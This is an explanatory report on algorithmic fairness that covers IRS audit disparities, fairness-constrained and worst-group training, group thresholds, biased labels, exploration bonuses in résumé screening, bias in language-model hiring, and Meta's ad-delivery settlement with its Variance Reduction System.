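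The IRS also planned two pilots of machine-learning models. The first, due to start in the 2025 fiscal year, was to test whether a model finds ineligible credit claims better than the Dependent Database, so the objective would stay the same. The second, which began in August 2024, selects credit claimants' returns for audits of their business expenses. This is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues proposed, but it covers only expenses, which the IRS can check by post, and much of the tax in the researchers' simulation came from hidden income. The IRS expected preliminary results from the second pilot in June 2025 and results from the first about a year after it started.

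The most visible change was a cut in audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims. The division that handles most credit audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. It more than doubled its other audits, from 64,526 to 160,107.

Cutting audits reduces the number of Black taxpayers audited, but does not by itself change how the IRS chooses which claimants to audit. If the IRS had cut its 2014 audits of claimants uniformly by 53%, the audit rate would have fallen from 2.99% to 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.49% for others. The gap would have shrunk by more than half, but Black claimants would still have been audited at 2.9 times the rate of others.

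In May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The agency had done a preliminary analysis of race under the new scoring model but thought it premature to report findings before most of the audits had closed. It planned to compare future results with the disparities in earlier studies, and agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. IRS officials said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. Applying that principle still requires choosing an objective, because the worker and the builder in the earlier example rank differently depending on whether noncompliance means overclaimed credits or all underreported tax.

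GAO lists all six of its recommendations to the IRS as open, and the agency's latest updates date from January 2025. The recommendations include measuring how often audits find no error, excluding those where the taxpayer never answered the IRS's letters, and checking the reliability of the custody and birth records. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported in September 2026 that audits still fell overwhelmingly on people with the highest and lowest incomes. Because these figures are broken down by income, they cannot show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

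### Whether the law requires a focus on credits

The IRS has reasons to check credit claims closely. Federal law requires agencies to report improper payments, and the IRS must send the White House budget office an annual plan with targets for reducing them. That plan has included audits of credit claims. The high audit rate also stems from a 1997 agreement between House Republicans and the Clinton administration to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement.

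Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. The increase came after the cut in audits, but one year's change can't show that the cut caused it. Audits also directly correct few of these payments, since the IRS audited fewer than 1.5% of Earned Income Tax Credit claims even in 2014.

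Elzayn and colleagues argue that the law leaves the IRS more freedom than this objection suggests. The rules on improper payments effectively require a minimum number of random audits to measure errors, but they do not directly limit changes to the number of claims the agency selects for ordinary audits. Congress also does not require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underreported tax. The IRS can therefore change its objective without new legislation, although it would still have to account for improper payments.

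In Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*, deputy commissioner Douglas O'Donnell also defended the IRS's process, saying that the agency "does not and will not consider race" when it selects and audits returns. None of the simulated models used race as an input either, yet they produced opposite disparities depending on whether they targeted overclaimed credits or all underreported tax.

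## Writing fairness or exploration into the training objective

The IRS simulations changed what the models predicted. Developers can instead keep the target variable and change the rest of the objective. They can limit the gap between groups, train the model to do better on the group it serves worst, or set a separate threshold for each group after training. They can also reward the system for choosing unfamiliar people, so that it learns their outcomes.

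### A limit on the gap between groups

Ordinary training looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, added a condition to that search:

minimise err(*h*) subject to *Mμ*(*h*) ≤ *c*

Here *h* is a classifier and err(*h*) is the share of people it gets wrong. *μ*(*h*) is a list of rates, such as the share of each group that *h* selects. *M* says which rates to compare, and *c* says how far apart they may be. A simple version for two groups is

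minimise err(*h*) subject to |selection rate in A − selection rate in B| ≤ *c*

Setting *c* to zero gives demographic parity, under which the classifier selects both groups at the same rate. The team also used equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same miss rate and the same false positive rate.

A small example shows how much such a limit can reduce accuracy. A lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and its scores match each applicant's actual chance of repaying.

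| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 30 |
| 40% | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone with a better than even chance of repaying, which means 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. On average, 18 of these 90 people will default, and 28 of the 110 rejected applicants would have repaid. That makes 46 errors among 200 people, or 23%.

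To equalise the approval rates, the lender can approve the 30 people in group B who have a 40% chance of repaying. Rejecting them produced 12 errors and approving them produces 18, so the total rises to 52, or 26%. Demographic parity therefore lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. Limiting the gap to 10 percentage points would require only 20 of these approvals and would lower accuracy by 2 points. The lender could also reach parity by turning away 30 good applicants from group A, but that would add 18 errors. If the 70 weaker applicants in group B each had only a 10% chance of repaying, however, approving 30 of them would add 24 errors. Turning away people in group A would then add fewer errors, so the formula would result in levelling down.

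Agarwal and colleagues solve the problem through a series of ordinary training runs. After each run, their program compares the groups' selection rates. If the gap is above the limit, it adds a penalty for selecting someone from the group with the higher rate and a reward for selecting someone from the other group, then trains again. With groups of equal size and a penalty of *s*, the lender approves members of group A whose chance of repaying is above (1 + *s*)/2 and members of group B whose chance is above (1 − *s*)/2. At *s* = 0.1 the thresholds are 55% and 45%, and nobody's decision changes. At *s* = 0.2 group B's threshold reaches 40%, where approving and rejecting the middle band score equally in the adjusted objective.

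A slightly smaller surcharge produces a rule that rejects all 30 of these people, and a slightly larger one produces a rule that approves them all, so the gap is either 30 points or zero. To get a gap of 10 points, the method randomly applies the first rule to a third of decisions and the second to the rest. An organisation that does not want chance to decide who gets a loan can pick one rule from the set, but it loses some accuracy or equality.

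The researchers tested the new method on four datasets, which covered income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and holding a prestigious job. Almost every method, including older ones, could greatly reduce the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data on prestigious jobs, where errors rose the most in relative terms. Reweighting the training data often left a substantial disparity. The new method generally matched or beat the alternatives, and it requires data on people's group membership only during training.

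It cannot require flags to be equally reliable in both groups, because it can only impose conditions on groups that are fixed before the classifier makes its decisions. It also cannot satisfy contradictory definitions of fairness at the same time.

### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach ignores the size of the gap and works on the group with the highest loss:

minimise over *θ* the largest of E[*loss*(*θ*) | group *g*]

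where *θ* stands for the model's parameters. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.10 on group A and 0.40 on group B, and another has 0.20 and 0.25. If group A supplies nine tenths of the records, the overall averages are 0.13 and 0.205, and ordinary training prefers the first model. Worst-group training prefers the second, because 0.25 is less than 0.40. It gains nothing by harming group A unless group B benefits.

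*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied this objective to large neural networks. Each group combined a label with a misleading clue. In a collection of 162,770 celebrity photographs, for example, the label was whether the person had blond hair and the clue was the person's sex. Only 1,387 photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by treating men as dark-haired. In a second task the clue was the background behind a bird, and in a third it was the presence of words such as "never" in a pair of sentences.

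The new objective alone often achieved little. A large network can memorise its training examples, which brings even the largest group loss close to zero. The objective then has almost nothing left to reduce, although the network still fails on new photographs of blond men. To prevent memorisation, the researchers had to stop training early or strongly penalise large parameters. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

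| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new objective | Worst group, new objective, stopped early | Average, ordinary training | Average, new objective, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

Early stopping alone does not work either. With the ordinary objective, it cut worst-group accuracy to 25.0% on hair colour and 6.7% on birds, which fits Hooker's point that networks learn rare cases late. When a network cannot fit every example, the objective determines which ones it fits poorly, and minimising the average loss leaves the rare ones poorly fitted.

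### Balancing the data instead

Worst-group training is slow and requires a group label for every training example. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested a cruder remedy, deleting examples at random until every group was the size of the smallest. For hair colour, this left four groups of 1,387 photographs each, together about 3% of the collection. They also tried keeping every example and drawing from small groups more often. The table shows worst-group accuracy and adds a fourth task, recognising toxic online comments.

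| Method | Hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Deleting examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Drawing small groups more often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Worst-group training | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Worst-group training came out ahead because of its results on the sentence pairs. On the other three tasks, deleting examples averaged 82.2% and worst-group training 81.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training was also about seven times as fast with deletion. The researchers suspected that worst-group training did better on the sentence pairs because the misleading words help with only a small proportion of them (about 7% contain one).

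Ordinary training also did far better here than in the earlier study, with 79.7% on hair colour instead of 41.1%, probably because Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a separate set of examples. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the four-task average fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for ordinary training, from 78.8% to 68.4% for deletion, and from 80.5% to 65.6% for worst-group training. A developer who knows the group of only a few people therefore does best to reserve those records for choosing between models. Ceccon and colleagues gave similar advice about scarce, carefully labelled records.

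More recent work has mostly confirmed that balancing competes well with other methods, but has found more ways it can fail. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) still rates it as competitive and recommends it for its speed. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), balancing groups consistently improved worst-group accuracy, but repeating or upweighting the records of small groups sometimes made performance collapse during training. Deleting records is therefore not interchangeable with upweighting small groups in a large network.

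*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports more favourable results for worst-group training, which generally corrected more of the problem than retraining on a small, balanced subset of the data but took longer. On one artificial dataset, a network that had misclassified nearly all of the minority examples got about half of them right after worst-group training, but became less accurate on the majority examples.

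How well both remedies work also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested several ways of dividing the same datasets. With both worst-group training and resampling, some divisions narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, while others widened it. A developer who balances by sex alone may therefore make things worse for a group the developer didn't define, such as the migrant women in particular postcodes whom Hans de Zwart worried about in Amsterdam.

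### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest method leaves the trained model alone and changes only the decision rule. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed approving a person in group *a* when

score > *tₐ*

and choosing the thresholds so that

Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

They called this condition equal opportunity. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. In the lending example, the most accurate rule approves 86% of the reliable applicants in group A and 55% of those in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to include the middle band raises that group's approval rate among reliable applicants to 82%.

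The researchers calculated the cost of several rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account within about two years. Their hypothetical lender made money on borrowers with more than an 82% chance of avoiding default, so one bad loan lost as much as about four and a half good ones earned.

| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
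|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among people who would repay, and among those who would default | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule kept nearly all the profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced profit by less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did. Equalised odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default less accurately for some groups, and the lender had to give up its better accuracy on white applicants. Equalised odds also made loans slightly harder to get for applicants in every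 group who would have repaid.

Hardt and colleagues thought the lost profit was part of the method's purpose. Under a race-blind rule, a lender that predicts poorly for one group turns away many of its reliable members. Equal opportunity shifts the loss to the lender, which gives it a reason to collect better information. They recommended adjusting thresholds only after a lender had exhausted ways to improve its data and inputs. The method requires the lender to know each applicant's race when deciding and to treat applicants differently because of it, which is legally risky.

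Calculations of this kind cannot show why a score differs between groups. Suppose one lender scores people on their financial record and then adjusts the score for race, or for something that reveals race, such as the language a family speaks at home. Another lender uses only income, which differs by race. Hardt and colleagues constructed a numerical example in which the two scores have exactly the same statistical relationship to race and repayment. Imposing equalised odds would remove the racial adjustment from the first lender's score but add one to the second's.

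### Constraints measured against a biased label

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and worst-group training all count errors against the recorded label. If the label is biased, a system can satisfy them and still be unfair. In the housing example, 200 families in group A and 400 in group B had broken heating, and 150 of those in group B never complained. A model that predicted complaints perfectly would have no misses or false positives in either group, so it would satisfy equalised odds while leaving 150 families with broken heating in group B, and none in group A, without a visit.

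A biased label can also make a fair system look unfair. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the example of predicting reoffending when the police are less likely to catch reoffenders from some groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and an algorithm flags 200 of the reoffenders and 100 of the other 700 people in each. The true false positive rate is 14% in both groups. If the police catch 40% of reoffenders in group A and 80% in the more heavily policed group B, the records will list the uncaught reoffenders as law-abiding.

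| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people with no recorded offence | 220 | 140 |
| All people with no recorded offence | 880 | 760 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 25% | 18% |
| True false positive rate | 14% | 14% |

To equalise the recorded rates, a developer would have to flag fewer innocent people in group A or more in group B. Either change would leave group B, which the police already watch more closely, with a larger share of the algorithm's mistaken flags.

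Estimates of how much accuracy a fairness constraint loses can be wrong for the same reason. In the lending example, approving the middle band of group B seemed to add six errors. But if the records understated repayment and these 30 people really had a 60% chance of repaying, approving them would produce 12 errors and rejecting them 18. Demographic parity would then raise the lender's accuracy by 3 percentage points, even though accuracy measured against the records would fall by 3.

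Demographic parity avoids part of the problem, because checking it requires no label. It sets how many people the system selects from each group, but the model still uses the label to decide which ones. A housing department that sent equal numbers of crews to both groups would still miss families who do not complain. Baumann warns more generally that quick fixes may reduce a measured disparity while leaving its cause in place. Hardt and colleagues also told users of their method to choose a reliable target first.

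In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) try to correct for biased labels directly by learning a weight for each training record, guided by a small second dataset whose labels are free of group bias. They report that their method is fairer and more accurate on standard datasets than methods that change the model. But someone still has to produce the unbiased dataset, which for the housing department would mean inspecting a sample of flats.

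### A bonus for unfamiliar applicants

Employers also have selective labels. A screening model trained on past hires tends to favour people who resemble them. One audit of such a model found that the two things it favoured most were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at school. An employer can learn about other applicants only by interviewing some of them, just as the bank has to lend to people it would have turned down.

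Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé screener that does this deliberately. Their data covered 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company between 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

The researchers compared two screeners with the same target, which was whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The first was a standard model that picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus:

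score = predicted chance + 1.96 × *B*

*B* = √[(*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)]

Here *x* is the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is the average applicant's, and *V* measures how much the training data vary in each characteristic and combination of characteristics. The bonus is large for applicants who are unusual in ways that are rare in the training data. With a bonus of this size, the score is the top of a 95% confidence range for the applicant's chance, so the screener ranks people by how good they could plausibly be.

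For a single yes-or-no trait, *B* is the distance from the average divided by the square root of *V*. Suppose 100 of 2,500 past interviewees studied theatre. The average is 0.04, and *V* is 2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 96. A theatre graduate gets a bonus of 1.96 × 0.96/√96 = 0.19, while everyone else gets 0.01. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 10% would score 0.29 and rank ahead of an economist with a predicted chance of 25%, who would score 0.26. After the company had interviewed another 300 theatre graduates, the bonus would fall to 0.09. The screener would then stop choosing theatre graduates if those 300 had done badly, but if they had done well, theatre graduates would have a higher predicted chance and no longer need the bonus.

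Li and colleagues trained both screeners on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose from later applications. Each picked as many people as the recruiters had and updated its predictions as it went. About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
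| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share of interviews that lead to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models had a much higher hiring yield than the recruiters, but the bonus lowered yield by 5 percentage points compared with the standard model. Over the 2,275 interviews in the test period, the model with the bonus would have produced about 114 fewer hires than the standard model, but nearly 390 more than the recruiters.

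The hiring yields are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. The researchers inferred their results from those of similar applicants who were interviewed. This would exaggerate the models' success if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data did not record. But the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the models saw. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those who scored high on the model with the bonus were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

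The bonus favors applicants with uncommon characteristics, whether or not they are disadvantaged. Asian applicants made up 57% of the people the recruiters chose and 43% of those the model with the bonus chose, partly because being Asian was common among applicants and earned little bonus. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and sex from this model, the Asian share rose to 63%, the white share fell from 33% to 23%, and the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share. The hiring yield dropped only slightly.

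A quota did much worse than the bonus. When the researchers required the standard model to match the racial mix of the applicants, its hiring yield fell to about 10%. They attributed the drop to timing. Applicants arrived in batches of 100, and the quota forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, however strong or weak the batch was. The model with the bonus could pick several from a strong batch and none from a weak one. A quota over a longer period might have reduced the yield less.

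The bonus also doesn't guarantee lasting diversity. In simulations where Black applicants steadily became stronger, the model with the bonus detected the change much sooner than the standard model, which rarely selected Black applicants. When the researchers instead simulated minority applicants becoming weaker, the model with the bonus selected far fewer of them. In the real data, however, its selection of Black and Hispanic applicants did not decline over 16 months.

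The study's main weakness is that it uses being hired as the model's target. Hiring depends on the company's own interviewers, so the label includes any prejudice they have, and exploring teaches the model more about whom they like. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. Those ratings gave no sign that recruiters were accepting a lower hiring yield to find better workers, but they are too few to rule this out. A company would also have to run the screener on live applications to find out whether it learns as intended.

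### Language models that screen applicants

An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model usually rents it from the company that trained it, so the employer cannot rebalance the training data or add a constraint to the objective. The developer can change how the model is trained. One common method is human-feedback training, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

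*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports a prejudice that human-feedback training had missed. The researchers gave language models texts with the same meaning in African American English and in standard American English, none of which mentioned race, and asked what the writer was like. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The training had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect. Raters can mark down an insulting sentence, but they cannot see a pattern that appears only across many answers. The models tested included GPT-4 and older systems, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

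Employers can still change the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested instructions not to discriminate. These worked in simple experiments, where the model saw little more than a résumé and a job description, but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between otherwise identical candidates of different races or sexes. The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues' results might suggest, so an employer cannot assume it knows which group a model will disadvantage.

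Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models' internal representations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and they found directions in those numbers that tracked a candidate's race or sex. As the model processed a résumé, they set its position along each of these directions to a neutral value. This typically cut the difference in interview rates to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5, with little effect on the models' other abilities. The edit requires no retraining, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers. An employer has that access if it runs a model with downloadable weights, and otherwise depends on the vendor. The edit also doesn't change the model's other criteria for rating candidates, including any preference for careers more common in one group.

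## Changing how a platform delivers advertisements

An employer that advertises a job on Facebook has even less control over the algorithm than one that rents a language model. The employer writes the ad, sets a budget and specifies who may see it. Meta, which owns Facebook, then uses an auction to decide which of those people see it. The auction can favour men over women, or one race over another, even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone.

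### How an auction skews the audience

Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an ad, it runs an auction among all the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's estimate of the chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score is a rating of the ad's content, including its image and text. Most advertisers give Meta a budget and let it bid for them, so Meta sets all three numbers and the advertiser sees none of them.

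Suppose a company advertises electrician jobs to every adult in a city. It bids $5 a click, the ad's quality score is worth 2 cents, and Meta correctly estimates that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. The ad is worth 17 cents in an auction for a man's attention (5 × 0.03 + 0.02) and 12 cents in an auction for a woman's. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 5 to 25 cents, the company wins 60% of the auctions for men and 35% of those for women. Although the company excluded nobody, 63% of the showings go to men when there are equal numbers of auctions for men and women.

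Differences in the price of reaching men and women can produce the same result even when both are equally interested in the ad. Suppose 2.5% of each group would click, so the ad is worth 14.5 cents in every auction. Clothing shops bid more to reach women, so the best competing ad is worth 5 to 25 cents for men but 9 to 29 cents for women. The company wins 47.5% of the auctions for men and 27.5% of those for women, and men again receive 63% of the showings.

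Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found this second effect in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They intended the ad to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Showing ads to young women costs more because other advertisers prize them as customers, so an algorithm that minimizes the cost of each showing will show the ad to men more often.

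Both skews can arise without a defective dataset. In the first example, the estimates of who would click are correct, and in the second they are the same for both sexes. But data problems can add to the skew. A click is a proxy for interest in a job, and clicks are selective labels, because Meta never learns whether people would have clicked on an ad it didn't show them.

The advertiser can't easily correct the skew either. Meta does not let advertisers in the United States, Canada and certain European countries target housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, according to a post by one of its vice-presidents, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The rule that stops employers from excluding women also prevents them from buying a second campaign for the women the first one missed.

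### Isolating the algorithm's part

An ad's audience can be skewed even if the platform's algorithm did not respond to the ad. For example, more men may have been online that day, or rival advertisers may have been bidding for women. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran different ads in pairs, at the same time and with the same target audience. Rival bids and the mix of people online affect both ads in a pair, so a difference between their audiences must come from how the platform handles the ads' content. Ali and colleagues found that Facebook's delivery was skewed by gender and race even though their targeting was neutral.

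The method is designed to exclude the effect that Lambrecht and Tucker found, because the higher price of showing ads to women would push both ads towards men. If one ad's audience is 70% male and the other's is 60% male, researchers using the test attribute the 10-point difference to the ads' content, but they can't tell from the test why both audiences are mostly male.

Race is harder to test than sex because Meta does not report the race of the people who saw an ad. Meta does report their location, so researchers use North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race and address. They upload lists of voters chosen so that a recipient's location indicates their likely race. Later paired tests by Imana and other researchers found skews in the delivery of job and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law.

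Google's ads may have similar problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an experiment with job ads on Facebook and Google, and concludes that the platforms target ads a second time without the advertiser's knowledge.

### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads and announced a settlement on the same day. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged direct and indirect discrimination. It challenged the options that let advertisers choose an audience by protected characteristics, a tool called Special Ad Audience, and the ad delivery algorithm. Because the case settled, no court ruled on these allegations.

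Special Ad Audience found Facebook users who resembled a group of people chosen by the advertiser. The department alleged that the tool could use race, religion and sex to find similar users. A landlord who started from a list of mostly white tenants might therefore have reached mostly white users. Meta agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of 2022.

Meta could not withdraw the delivery algorithm without replacing it, since some ad has to win each auction. The settlement gave Meta until December 2022 to build a system that would reduce disparities by race, ethnicity and sex. If the Justice Department found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

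Meta called its answer the Variance Reduction System and launched it for American housing ads in January 2023. "Variance" here means the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did, and has nothing to do with the variance in Chen and colleagues' breakdown of a model's errors. Meta calculates it separately for sex and for race:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

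An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The delivery ratio is a group's share of an ad's impressions. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad impressions, from every advertiser, that the ad's target audience received in the previous 30 days. The groups are men and women for sex, and African American, Hispanic, white and other for race.

Suppose a landlord targets 1,000 men, who each saw 400 ads of all kinds last month, and 1,000 women, who each saw 600. The eligible ratios are 40% for men and 60% for women. Meta shows the landlord's ad 2,000 times, 1,100 of them to men, so the delivery ratios are 55% for men and 45% for women. The variance is ½ × (15% + 15%), or 15%. To bring it to zero, Meta would have to move 15% of the impressions, or 300, from men to women.

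The benchmark in this example comes from Meta's past deliveries. If Meta had used the number of people instead, the eligible ratios would have been 50% each and the variance only 5%. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the American advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier deliveries, which may have been skewed.

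Measuring sex and race separately can also miss disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the benchmark, and Meta splits an ad's impressions equally between Black women and white men. Each sex and each race gets half the impressions, so both variances are zero, although no Black man or white woman has seen the ad. The lawsuit also covered religion, disability, family status and national origin, which the system does not measure.

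### Adjusting the bids

While an ad is running, the system periodically measures its variance and changes the bids to reduce it. In effect, the auction formula becomes

total value = multiplier × bid × estimated action rate + quality score

A machine-learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid for each potential viewer. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex. Meta gets users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and ZIP code, much as the tax researchers did. It uses this information only to measure the ad's audience as a whole, and adds random noise to protect privacy. The adjustment somewhat resembles the penalties and rewards in constrained training, except that Meta applies it during delivery.

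In the electrician example, Meta could multiply the bid by 1.5 for women. The ad would then be worth 17 cents in every auction, and the company would win 60% of the auctions for both sexes. Or Meta could multiply the bid by two thirds for men. The ad would then be worth 12 cents, and the company would win 35% of the auctions for both sexes. Either change would make the variance zero if the benchmark is half men and half women. The table assumes that there are 1,000 auctions for each sex and that the winner pays what the best rival's ad was worth.

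| | Showings to men | Showings to women | Total cost | Cost per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 600 | 350 | $96 | 10.1 cents |
| Higher bids for women | 600 | 600 | $132 | 11 cents |
| Lower bids for men | 350 | 350 | $60 | 8.5 cents |

Lowering bids for men is levelling down unless Meta uses the savings to show the ad in more auctions. Raising bids for women gives women 250 more showings and takes none from men, but the advertiser must pay $36 more. If its budget stays at $96, it can buy about 870 showings, or 435 for each sex. Women still see the ad more often, but total showings fall because the additional auctions have stronger rival bids and so cost more to win.

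### The targets and the reviewer

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on coverage targets, which set the percentage of housing ads whose variance must be no more than 10% and the percentage for which it must be no more than 5%. Not every ad has to meet these limits. The targets rose in stages during 2023. The department and Meta also chose the consulting firm Guidehouse as the outside reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the department's consent.

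The table gives the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from Guidehouse's first report (June 2023) and its fourth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers January to April 2024.

| Variance no more than | First target | First result | Final target | Result in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| 5% by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
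| 10% by race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| 5% by race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met every target, though the margins were mostly narrower for race than for sex. For ads with at least 300 impressions, which had separate targets, the margin for race at the 10% threshold was only 1.3 percentage points (81.4% against a target of 80.1%).

Guidehouse recalculated these percentages and got exactly Meta's figures, but this was a limited check because it started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. It had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results changed with the noise added for privacy and with the probability threshold Meta uses to assign someone to a racial group. Meta had also left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, and until mid-January 2024 a software fault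 had made some of its audience samples too small. Guidehouse calculated that the problems it found in the real data, even combined, could not have pushed Meta below its targets.

The settlement obliges Meta to give the reviewer, Guidehouse, whatever it needs to verify compliance. Imana and colleagues think the review falls short of an independent audit because Guidehouse doesn't buy test ads, has no access to Meta's internal data and receives no information about costs. A reviewer who checks only variance would not notice if advertisers were paying more to reach fewer people.

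The coverage targets also count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving large ones alone. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which had received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The racial target at the 10% threshold lets Meta leave out 19% of ads. If Meta left out the largest 19%, about 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. The 5% threshold exempts 39% of ads, and leaving out the largest 39% would raise the uncorrected share to 90%.

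These calculations show what the settlement permits, but there is no evidence that Meta has chosen its ads this way. They also assume that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate coverage targets for large and small campaigns, which would close the loophole whether or not Meta has used it.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice, once with the system on and once with it off. Advertisers switch it on by labelling an ad as a housing ad. Meta requires that label on real housing ads, so the researchers couldn't run those with the system off. They instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

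Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The audiences came from lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The team tested each of the six ads for racial variance and for gender variance on three separate audiences, making 36 pairs.

The system reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. There was less gender variance to reduce, because it was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

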